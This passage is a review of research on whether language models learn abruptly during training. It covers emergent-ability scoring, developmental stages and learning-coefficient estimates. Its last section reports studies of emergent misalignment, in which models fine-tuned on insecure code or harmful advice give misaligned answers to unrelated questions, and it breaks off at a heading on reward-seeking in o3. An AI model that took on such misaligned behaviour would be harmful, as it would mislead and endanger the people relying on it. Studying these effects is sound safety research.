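The experiments on BERT and the biography model support Nanda's view of the order in which to do the work. Chen and colleagues could design their penalty only because others had found grammatical attention heads in finished models, and Zucchet and colleagues relied on existing accounts of recall. But studying finished models could not establish whether BERT needed those heads to learn grammar, or what kept the biography model on its plateau.

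Training is also hard to study because each intervention requires a new run, which is expensive. Barez and colleagues note that researchers rarely manipulate training data in a controlled way at realistic scale. In one exception they describe, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data differently for each model. Filtering kept the models from acquiring knowledge that served as a proxy for dangerous biology, and the researchers did not identify a circuit first.

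## Arithmetic scores and jumps created or hidden by the measure

A right-or-wrong score can create a jump by itself, so Chen and colleagues checked that the changes in BERT stayed abrupt under continuous scores. The best-known dispute about this problem concerns arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. They say three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest model got 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions right.

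This comparison is between finished models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, so it doesn't show whether any of them learned addition suddenly during training. The largest model might have improved steadily from one checkpoint to the next, and a smooth trend across sizes could also hide sudden learning within each run.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. An exact-match score gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, then for an answer with L digits

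exact-match score = p^L

The table applies this to a five-digit answer.

| Probability of getting each digit right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Between the first and second rows, p rises by 0.3 but the exact-match score rises by only 0.03. When p rises by another 0.3, the score rises by about 0.30. The number of wrong digits falls by 1.5 both times. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the first row answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

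Digits are not independent, since one missed carry can spoil several of them. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted this and used the formula only to predict the general shape of the curves. They tested the prediction on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scores rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

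They found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities Jason Wei listed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or choosing the right option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. They also created jumps by changing the measure. Small image networks produced smoothly better reconstructions as the networks grew, but counting only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff made the ability seem to appear suddenly.

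The arithmetic experiment had no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so it could not show how performance changed across that gap. Edit distance is an imperfect measure of addition because it treats 5,433 and 9,432 as equally close to 5,432, though one is wrong by 1 and the other by 4,000. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

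### Jumps that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among LaMDA models too small to score above chance, which supports that explanation. But on the three tasks with written answers, loss also began to fall faster at the model size where the score rose sharply. The jumps on three such tasks also remained when answers could earn partial credit, including under BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words or phrases.

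Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these two scores are themselves sharp. For example, BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because the answer contains no four-word sequence to match. Their own test for emergence, which divides the total change in a score by the typical step between neighbouring models, can also miss a large jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total change is 85 and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used, even though the final step is 70 points.

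Checkpoints provide stronger evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked two multiple-choice tests in English and Chinese. Accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This shared turning point is a weaker finding than a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly together. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since others appear in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples and inside the network.

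### Models that either learn the skill or don't

Most studies of model size train one model at each size, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly failed.

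This can produce a jump. Suppose a successful model scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores 0, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The average score rises from 18 to 36, 54 and 72 per cent. With only one run at each size, however, the most likely scores are 0, 0, 90 and 90 per cent, a jump between the second and third sizes. A lucky or unlucky seed could move the jump to another size.

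In the experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of successful models and their average score mostly grew gradually. The whole distribution changed suddenly once, between two and three layers. No two-layer model succeeded, but some three-layer models did very well. Models therefore seem to need a minimum size to learn the skill, and chance decides which models above that size learn it.

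The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so the scoring did not create them. Two clusters also appeared in a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers reset this model's last attention layer and output layer 80 times and trained each copy further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10 per cent of the new training data, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. A score of zero means that a copy failed to answer in the required format, so these clusters mainly separate models that learned the format from those that did not.

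These results partly support both sides. Individual models can differ sharply in what they have learned, even on a continuous score. But when a series has one model per size, as GPT-3 does, a jump may reflect a chance of success that rises smoothly with size.

### Smooth curves made of small jumps

Averaging can also hide abrupt changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn many separate skills, which they call quanta. Each skill is either learned or not, and models learn the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th skill helps on a share of examples proportional to

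1 / k^(α+1)

and each skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, then after n skills the remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

When α is 1, a model that has learned 10 skills still has 5.8 per cent of the avoidable loss, and one that has learned 100 has 0.6 per cent. The hundredth skill removes only 0.006 per cent of the original avoidable loss, too little to show on the average curve. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls with model size in the same way as it does with the number of skills learned.

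The researchers used an artificial dataset of 500 tasks to confirm that this can happen. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, and some tasks were much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

The results for language were less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved across several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting the second kind of token takes several skills. This explanation makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because a sharp curve can be explained by one skill and a smooth curve by many. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they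 had only one run at each size.

Later theories agree with parts of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of separate subtasks but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

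### Grouping examples by their loss histories

To find jumps hidden in an average, researchers usually have to guess which skill to measure. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that groups examples without being told the skills:

1. At regular checkpoints, find the directions in the space of weights along which the loss curves most sharply.
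2. For each example, estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each direction. This is the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training, and group examples whose totals along a direction follow similar curves.

Suppose the slope of the loss on one token is −2 along the first direction and +1 along the second, and the weights move 0.1 and 0.15 along them, respectively. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.15. The ordinary loss falls by only 0.05, which hides most of the first movement's effect.

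The researchers tested POLCA on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying. In the best of these groups for carrying, only 51 per cent of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in POLCA's best group. In 35.5 per cent of POLCA's groups, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss, the sharpest change came after the ordinary loss had levelled off.

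The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because it groups the tokens separately for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce one nearly pure group. It also discards directions and tokens for which the loss rises overall. In a model trained on Wikipedia, Kangaslahti and colleagues found groups with a clear grammatical pattern, such as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Similar changes in loss during training suggest that the tokens in a group depend on the same skill, but identifying the components responsible would still require circuit analysis.

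### Progress while the loss is flat

Sometimes neither a continuous score nor a finer grouping of examples reveals progress. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a single task, which was to tell whether a few relevant input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. With three relevant bits, a network that uses only two of them does no better than guessing, because the third bit is random. In most networks, error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

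Two results count against the explanation that training searches at random until it finds the right bits. No network in a million trials succeeded almost at once, as some would under random search. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

The researchers theorise that training steadily strengthens the weights on the relevant bits. They analysed an idealised network that multiplies several weighted sums, each containing one relevant bit. As in the three-number toy model of the induction circuit, the product stays small until all the relevant weights have grown. Barak and colleagues proved that when such a network learns in continuous time, its error is at least 49 per cent for almost all the time before it succeeds. The weights make continual progress that doesn't show up in the loss or the error. Nanda and colleagues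 later used progress measures to show the same for modular addition.

### Evidence for calling a change abrupt

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes in the score, the subset of examples and the prompt, and whether a mechanism accounts for it. The experiments on seeds and checkpoints suggest two more checks. For a particular change, a researcher could:

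1. Score the same outputs with a continuous measure, on enough questions to detect rare successes.
2. Add model sizes or checkpoints inside the apparent jump, to see whether it stays narrow.
3. Repeat the training with other seeds and plot every run separately.
4. Reword the prompt, in case the model has the skill but fails to follow the format.
5. Split the examples by the skill they require, especially if the average is smooth.
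6. Measure the proposed mechanism at each checkpoint, and intervene on it during training.

The first five checks concern performance, and a claim that performance changed abruptly does not need to pass the sixth. GPT-3's addition fails the first check and has not been tested against the second or third, so the evidence supports a sharp rise in its exact-match score but not a sudden gain in its ability to add. The change that accompanies induction heads has stronger support, since it appears in a continuous measure and in many models, and altering the architecture changes when it occurs. On the odd-or-even task, performance changes abruptly, and the change also appears in the loss and recurs across seeds, but the sixth check would show that the weights behind it grow gradually.

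## Developmental stages found from the shape of the loss

Researchers can measure a mechanism at every checkpoint only if they already know what it is. Nanda and colleagues, for example, had to find the five frequencies in the trained addition network before they could track them. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find transitions without such knowledge in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, first released as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They estimated how freely the weights at each checkpoint could change without raising the loss, and divided training into stages at the points where this estimate levelled off. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability, the study of how models learn, as one of six research orientations in the field.

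### Measuring the room around a minimum

Different weights can give a network the same behaviour. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular. Much of classical statistics assumes that different weights always give different predictions, and Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models that violate this assumption.

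The theory measures redundancy by a volume. Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and the formula leaves out a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to change the weights with little effect on the loss. Hoogland and colleagues call such a minimum more degenerate.

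With a single weight w, the volume is just the length of the range that w can occupy.

| ε | Length of the range if the loss is w² | Length of the range if the loss is w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

A loss of w² is below ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For w⁴ the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss is a sum of terms in different weights, their contributions add up, so λ for w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

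The coefficient therefore works roughly like a count of the weights in use, and researchers also treat it as a measure of complexity. It does not measure steepness. A loss of 100w² allows a range one-tenth as long as w² does, but both ranges shrink at the same rate as the allowed loss falls, so λ is still 1/2. Measures based on second derivatives do reflect steepness, but they do not distinguish w⁴ from an unused weight, because both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum.

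Watanabe's original coefficient describes the weights with the lowest possible loss. The local version is more practical because training rarely reaches those weights, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out.

### Why learning might happen in stages

The connection to stages comes from Bayesian statistics, which gives every set of weights a probability and updates the probabilities as examples arrive. After n examples, the region around a minimum has a free energy of approximately

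F = n × loss + λ × ln n

and its probability is proportional to e^(−F). The first term favours accurate solutions, and the second favours solutions with a low λ. The first grows faster, so accuracy matters more as examples accumulate.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 20, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. After 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,284 and 1,461, and nearly all the probability is on the simple solution. After 100,000 examples, they are about 11,230 and 10,576, and the complex solution is more probable. The free energies are equal at about 31,000 examples. Around that point, roughly 1,100 more examples shift the odds from 150 to 1 against the complex solution to 150 to 1 in its favour.

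Ordinary training keeps no such probabilities and follows a single set of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy. They support the analogy by citing Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), who found that both Bayesian inference and ordinary training switched rapidly between solutions in small autoencoders. The estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the same time as these switches.

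### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Researchers cannot calculate the volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so they sample from it. Starting at the checkpoint's weights, w*, a program takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. Then

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

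where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. In the one-weight examples, if nβ is 1,000 and the pull is negligible, the average loss is 0.0005 for w² and 0.00025 for w⁴. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1/2 and 1/4, as it should.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced this estimator, tested it on hundreds of networks with no ReLU or similar function, for which theory gives the true value. The right step size varied between models and even between regions of the same model's weights.

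### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps. They estimated λ at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and put a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

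| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens usually follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

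Around the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible for a model that uses only the current token. Until then, removing positional information had almost no effect on the loss, but afterwards it increased the loss. During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose, well before the second-layer heads showed the induction pattern.

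These boundaries are hard to see in the model's loss curve. They are fairly repeatable, since all five runs with different seeds went through LM1 to LM4, although LM5 divided further in three of them. For reasons still unexplained, the estimated λ fell during LM3, so by this measure the model became simpler while its previous-token heads were forming.

In a second experiment, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters was given pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. At first it predicted zero whatever the examples were, and then it learned to infer the rule from them. In its third and fourth stages, λ fell, many weights in the final rescaling step went to zero, and the model got worse on unusually large inputs. Measures based on second derivatives detected only one of the four boundaries between its stages.

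### Coefficients for single attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the method to each head of the same language model by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. The 16 curves began alike and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple procedure had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common token sequences.

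The researchers also measured the loss on different kinds of text. The model's two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient than the other on computer code, which suggested that it had partly specialised in code. Ablation supported this, because the predictions that worsened most after removing that head more often involved punctuation and special characters. The standard test on repeated random tokens would classify both simply as induction heads.

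A third measurement used text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler token sequences. During LM3, the coefficients of some first-layer heads on this text began to fall while those of second-layer heads rose. The second-layer coefficients started to fall only in LM5, and by much less. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues took this as a sign that heads in the two layers had begun to work together on more complicated sequences, and found further evidence for such a circuit with other methods. This is a better example of discovery than the five stages, because the coefficients led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described.

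### Patterning

Matching a curve to known events cannot show that the measurement has identified what drives them. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used related measurements to choose changes to the training data, then retrained the model to see whether its circuits changed as predicted.

They began with susceptibilities. A susceptibility estimates how the average extra loss from varying one head's weights would change if a particular token counted slightly more in training. In matrix form,

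change in structure = χ × change in data

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. To produce a desired change in structure, the researchers invert this relation. Suppose there are two kinds of token and two structural measures, and each kind affects only one measure. If one unit of extra weight on the second kind raises the second measure by 0.5, then raising that measure by 1 takes two units.

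For the 3-million-parameter language model, each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Earlier work had found that the second-largest pattern of variation among them separates repeated token pairs from other text, and induction heads and their partners from other heads. Wang and Murfet scored every token along this pattern and used the score to set the token's weight in the loss. Tokens with scores below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight, such as 2.5 for a score of −1 in the experiment where the lowest-scoring tokens got 4.

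Each condition had four models. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and matched prefixes more strongly than in ordinary training. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with a weight of 4 often had three.

This is stronger evidence than matching curves, because the researchers derived the intervention from the measurements and the circuit responded in the predicted direction. But someone who knew about induction heads could have made the same prediction. Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying with HAPAX, a simple rule about repeated pairs that needed no susceptibilities. They also ran a control with randomly chosen tokens, which the patterning experiment lacks. The reweighting that removed the induction tokens also altered how heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

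A second task was harder to predict by intuition. Small transformers had to say whether a sequence of brackets was properly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting each type of bracket. Testing a model on the left-out sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a model that checks nesting rejects them.

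Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other, and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 per cent |
| More sequences that are nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.4 per cent |
| More sequences whose counts differ by two, mostly with too many closing brackets early on | 49.7 per cent |

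The first change worked as planned. It raised λ for models that check nesting, barely affected it for models that count, and led all 100 new models to count. The second was meant to shift models towards nesting by raising λ for counting. The models did shift towards nesting, but λ fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method based on very small ones.

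The method also requires a lot of computation. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and note that Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), a group that included Murfet, had already estimated λ at the scale of a billion parameters.

### Following features across checkpoints

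Another method that needs no known circuit looks at activations instead of the loss. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several sets of activations at once. Here it read the activations that every checkpoint produced for the same token at one middle layer, and represented them with a single list of features:

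f = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t + b)

reconstruction at checkpoint t = D_t f + b_t

In these formulas, a_t is the activation at checkpoint t, E_t and D_t are learned matrices, b and b_t are learned constants, and σ keeps most features at zero. Each feature has its own column in every D_t. Training penalises the length of these columns, so a feature's column is close to zero at any checkpoint where the feature is absent. If the column has length 0 at step 500, 0.2 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 10,000, the feature formed mostly between steps 2,000 and 10,000.

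The features fell into two broad groups. Some existed in the random starting network, weakened abruptly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form at about step 1,000. Features that existed both before and after that step turned almost perpendicular to their earlier directions, then rotated slowly. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually, so not everything changed in one jump.

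Ge and colleagues divided training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. In the first phase, the loss fell quickly towards the level a model could reach using only the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Most interpretable features formed only in the second phase.

The order of events resembles the one Hoogland and colleagues found with different models and methods. In both studies, the model learned token pairs first, then information about the previous token, and then induction. In Pythia 6.9B, previous-token features appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues had found that induction heads form in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. These findings need not conflict, because a model can keep developing features for particular repeated words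 long after its induction heads form.

Researchers can also link crosscoder features to behaviour. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features marking the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Unlike with λ, researchers can interpret these features immediately by reading the passages that activate each one. But the crosscoder covers only one layer and does not show how features connect. It also needs more compute for every added checkpoint, which limits how precisely researchers can date a change.

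### Estimates on a slope

Theory defines λ only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually still moving downhill. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, worked out what the usual estimator gives on a straight slope:

estimate = −t² × h² × (steepness)²

where t is the nβ of the earlier formula and h is the distance the sampler can wander. If t is 100, h is 0.01 and the steepness is 0.5, the estimate is −0.25. Doubling h changes it to −1, although the loss is the same and a true λ is never negative. Away from a minimum, then, part of the estimate reflects the slope and the sampler's settings.

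Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when they pulled the sampler strongly towards the checkpoint, but they say why this works is an open problem. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of the estimates for different heads more than their actual values. The stage boundaries rely even less on those values, since they only mark where the curve levels off. Where they fall also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the slope that counts as flat.

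Noise can hide a turning point. Cai studied five small image networks with a different estimator, based on how much the loss varies between samples. At one checkpoint, 77.5 per cent of the measured variation came from evaluating the loss on random batches of data. After Cai corrected for this, the estimate fell and then rose in all five runs, whereas the uncorrected estimate kept falling. The problem should be smaller for the estimator Hoogland and colleagues used, because it relies on an average, in which random errors mostly cancel.

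### Other explanations for the stages

The researchers could also easily match the five stages to events, because earlier studies of similar models had already described most of the changes they looked for. With enough measurements, something will probably change during any long stretch of training. The agreement between seeds makes the boundaries less likely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the researchers matched each one to the right event.

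The evidence comes mainly from very small models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning, but again on a toy problem. As the network learned to find routes through a grid, estimates of λ also rose rapidly when it moved from one strategy to the next. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up in the coefficient for a whole model, so a large language model could form many smaller circuits without producing a plateau.

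Stages could also arise because training slows near saddle points, as in the product toy model of the induction circuit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces a transformer to two main quantities, the strength of attention to the previous token and the strength of matching. The loss is flat when both are near zero, drops steeply when both are around 1, and then flattens again. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) uses a similar model to calculate how long a network with small starting weights takes to acquire in-context learning.

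These accounts explain a delay and a sudden drop without using Bayesian probabilities, but researchers must know the mechanism before they can write down the model. The two approaches are compatible, since λ could detect a change that a saddle point causes. Neither yet explains the stages in which λ falls. In the standard theory of saddle-to-saddle training, a network only becomes more complex, and the usual Bayesian transition also raises λ.

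Hoogland and colleagues leave to future work whether changes in λ cause changes in a model's structure, and the title of the published version replaces "Drives" with "and". The bracket experiment comes closest to testing this, because Wang and Murfet chose the data for its effect on λ. But extra examples that are hard for the nesting rule might also slow gradient descent towards that rule, which could produce the same shift towards counting.

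## A sudden shift while fine-tuning on harmful advice

An abrupt change during training would matter most for safety if it gave a model a harmful trait. Researchers have looked for such a change in emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whereas the original model never did.

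Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions picked for their interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

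### An adapter with one direction

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built simpler versions of the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, the resulting misalignment reached 40 per cent and appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

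The smallest version leaves the model's own weights frozen and trains only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to one weight matrix W. If x is the matrix's input, then

output = W x + s (a · x) b

Training adjusts the vectors a and b, while the scale s stays fixed. The adapter measures how far the input points along a and adds that amount of b to the output. Everything the model learns from the bad advice has to fit into these two vectors, so researchers can plot how b moves during training. A rank-32 adapter adds 32 such terms, and many different sets of vectors give the same total, so one vector may change direction with no effect on the model.

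To detect a turn at step t, researchers compare the vector v with its values five steps earlier and later:

turn at t = cosine similarity of (v at t − 5, minus v at t) and (v at t + 5, minus v at t)

The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), the two differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the result is 0 because the turn is a right angle. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states, in which the turn coincided with the change in behaviour.

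The scale s affects when the behaviour seems to change. In this invented example, the adapter's effect grows steadily from 0 to 1 during training, and the logit of a harmful answer, relative to a harmless one, is s × effect − 4. The table gives the probability of the harmful answer.

| Adapter's effect | s = 4 | s = 8 | s = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
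| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

Doubling s halves the effect needed to make the harmful answer as likely as the harmless one. Researchers can change s in a saved adapter without retraining it. If b has turned towards a harmful direction but is still short, the model may answer harmlessly at the normal scale and harmfully at a larger one. Changing the scale does not shift the turn, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

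### A replication that found the turn but not the jump

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment, and their rank-1 adapter changed direction suddenly at around step 200. But the change did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again. The misalignment scores they cite come from a rank-32 adapter, so the difference in timing is weaker evidence against the link than it would be if both measurements came from the same run.

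They also found that a superficial property of the data, the length of the answers, could create a sudden change. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice did not misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model.

### Evidence from other training runs

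Betley and colleagues tested checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 steps, using five random seeds. They judged sampled answers and also measured the log-probability the model gave to misaligned choices, which can reveal changes too small to alter the answers. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ after about 40 steps. From then on, the log-probability of misaligned choices rose steadily, with no jump, in the models trained on insecure code.

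Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment rose mostly smoothly as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. Misalignment could still change suddenly during training, since the loss itself sometimes fell quickly and then levelled off.

Schreiber and Goldstein report a sharper change in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.1. They compared copies trained on secure and insecure code for 40 steps. The two were about equally aligned until step 8, when the copy trained on insecure code had learned 93 per cent of its task. Its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had on average 93 per cent of the final skill. They conclude that stopping training early can usually prevent misalignment, but Betley and colleagues doubt that such a simple measure would work.

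A checkpoint counted as safe if its alignment score was not significantly worse than that of the secure-code copy. A small early decline could therefore go unnoticed, which would make misalignment seem to start later than it did. The timing also depended on the data. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the model had learned only 39 per cent of the task, and stopping early enough to prevent it would have meant losing much of the skill.

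Differences in training data may also explain why studies disagree about the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and each had over 200 billion parameters. All 12 became misaligned when trained on medical advice, which is consistent with the work of Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who made small misaligned models.

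### Order parameters for behaviour

A model's answers can change in many ways at once, so a sudden shift in its output need not be a shift in its alignment. Arnold and Lörch (2025) used order parameters to measure how a model's answers changed during fine-tuning, and separated changes in alignment from other changes, such as those in style and persona. In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes two phases. One example is the magnetisation of iron, which disappears when the metal is heated past a certain temperature.

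Schreiber and Goldstein found that alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total shift in behaviour. Alignment also deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A jump in an overall measure of behaviour could therefore come almost entirely from style, and would not show when the model became misaligned.

The evidence for an abrupt change is therefore mixed. Some runs show a sharp turn in the adapter or a sharp drop in alignment, but the most detailed behavioural measure rises steadily, and the one direct replication did not find that the turn and the misalignment coincide.

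### Reward-seeking during one run of o3

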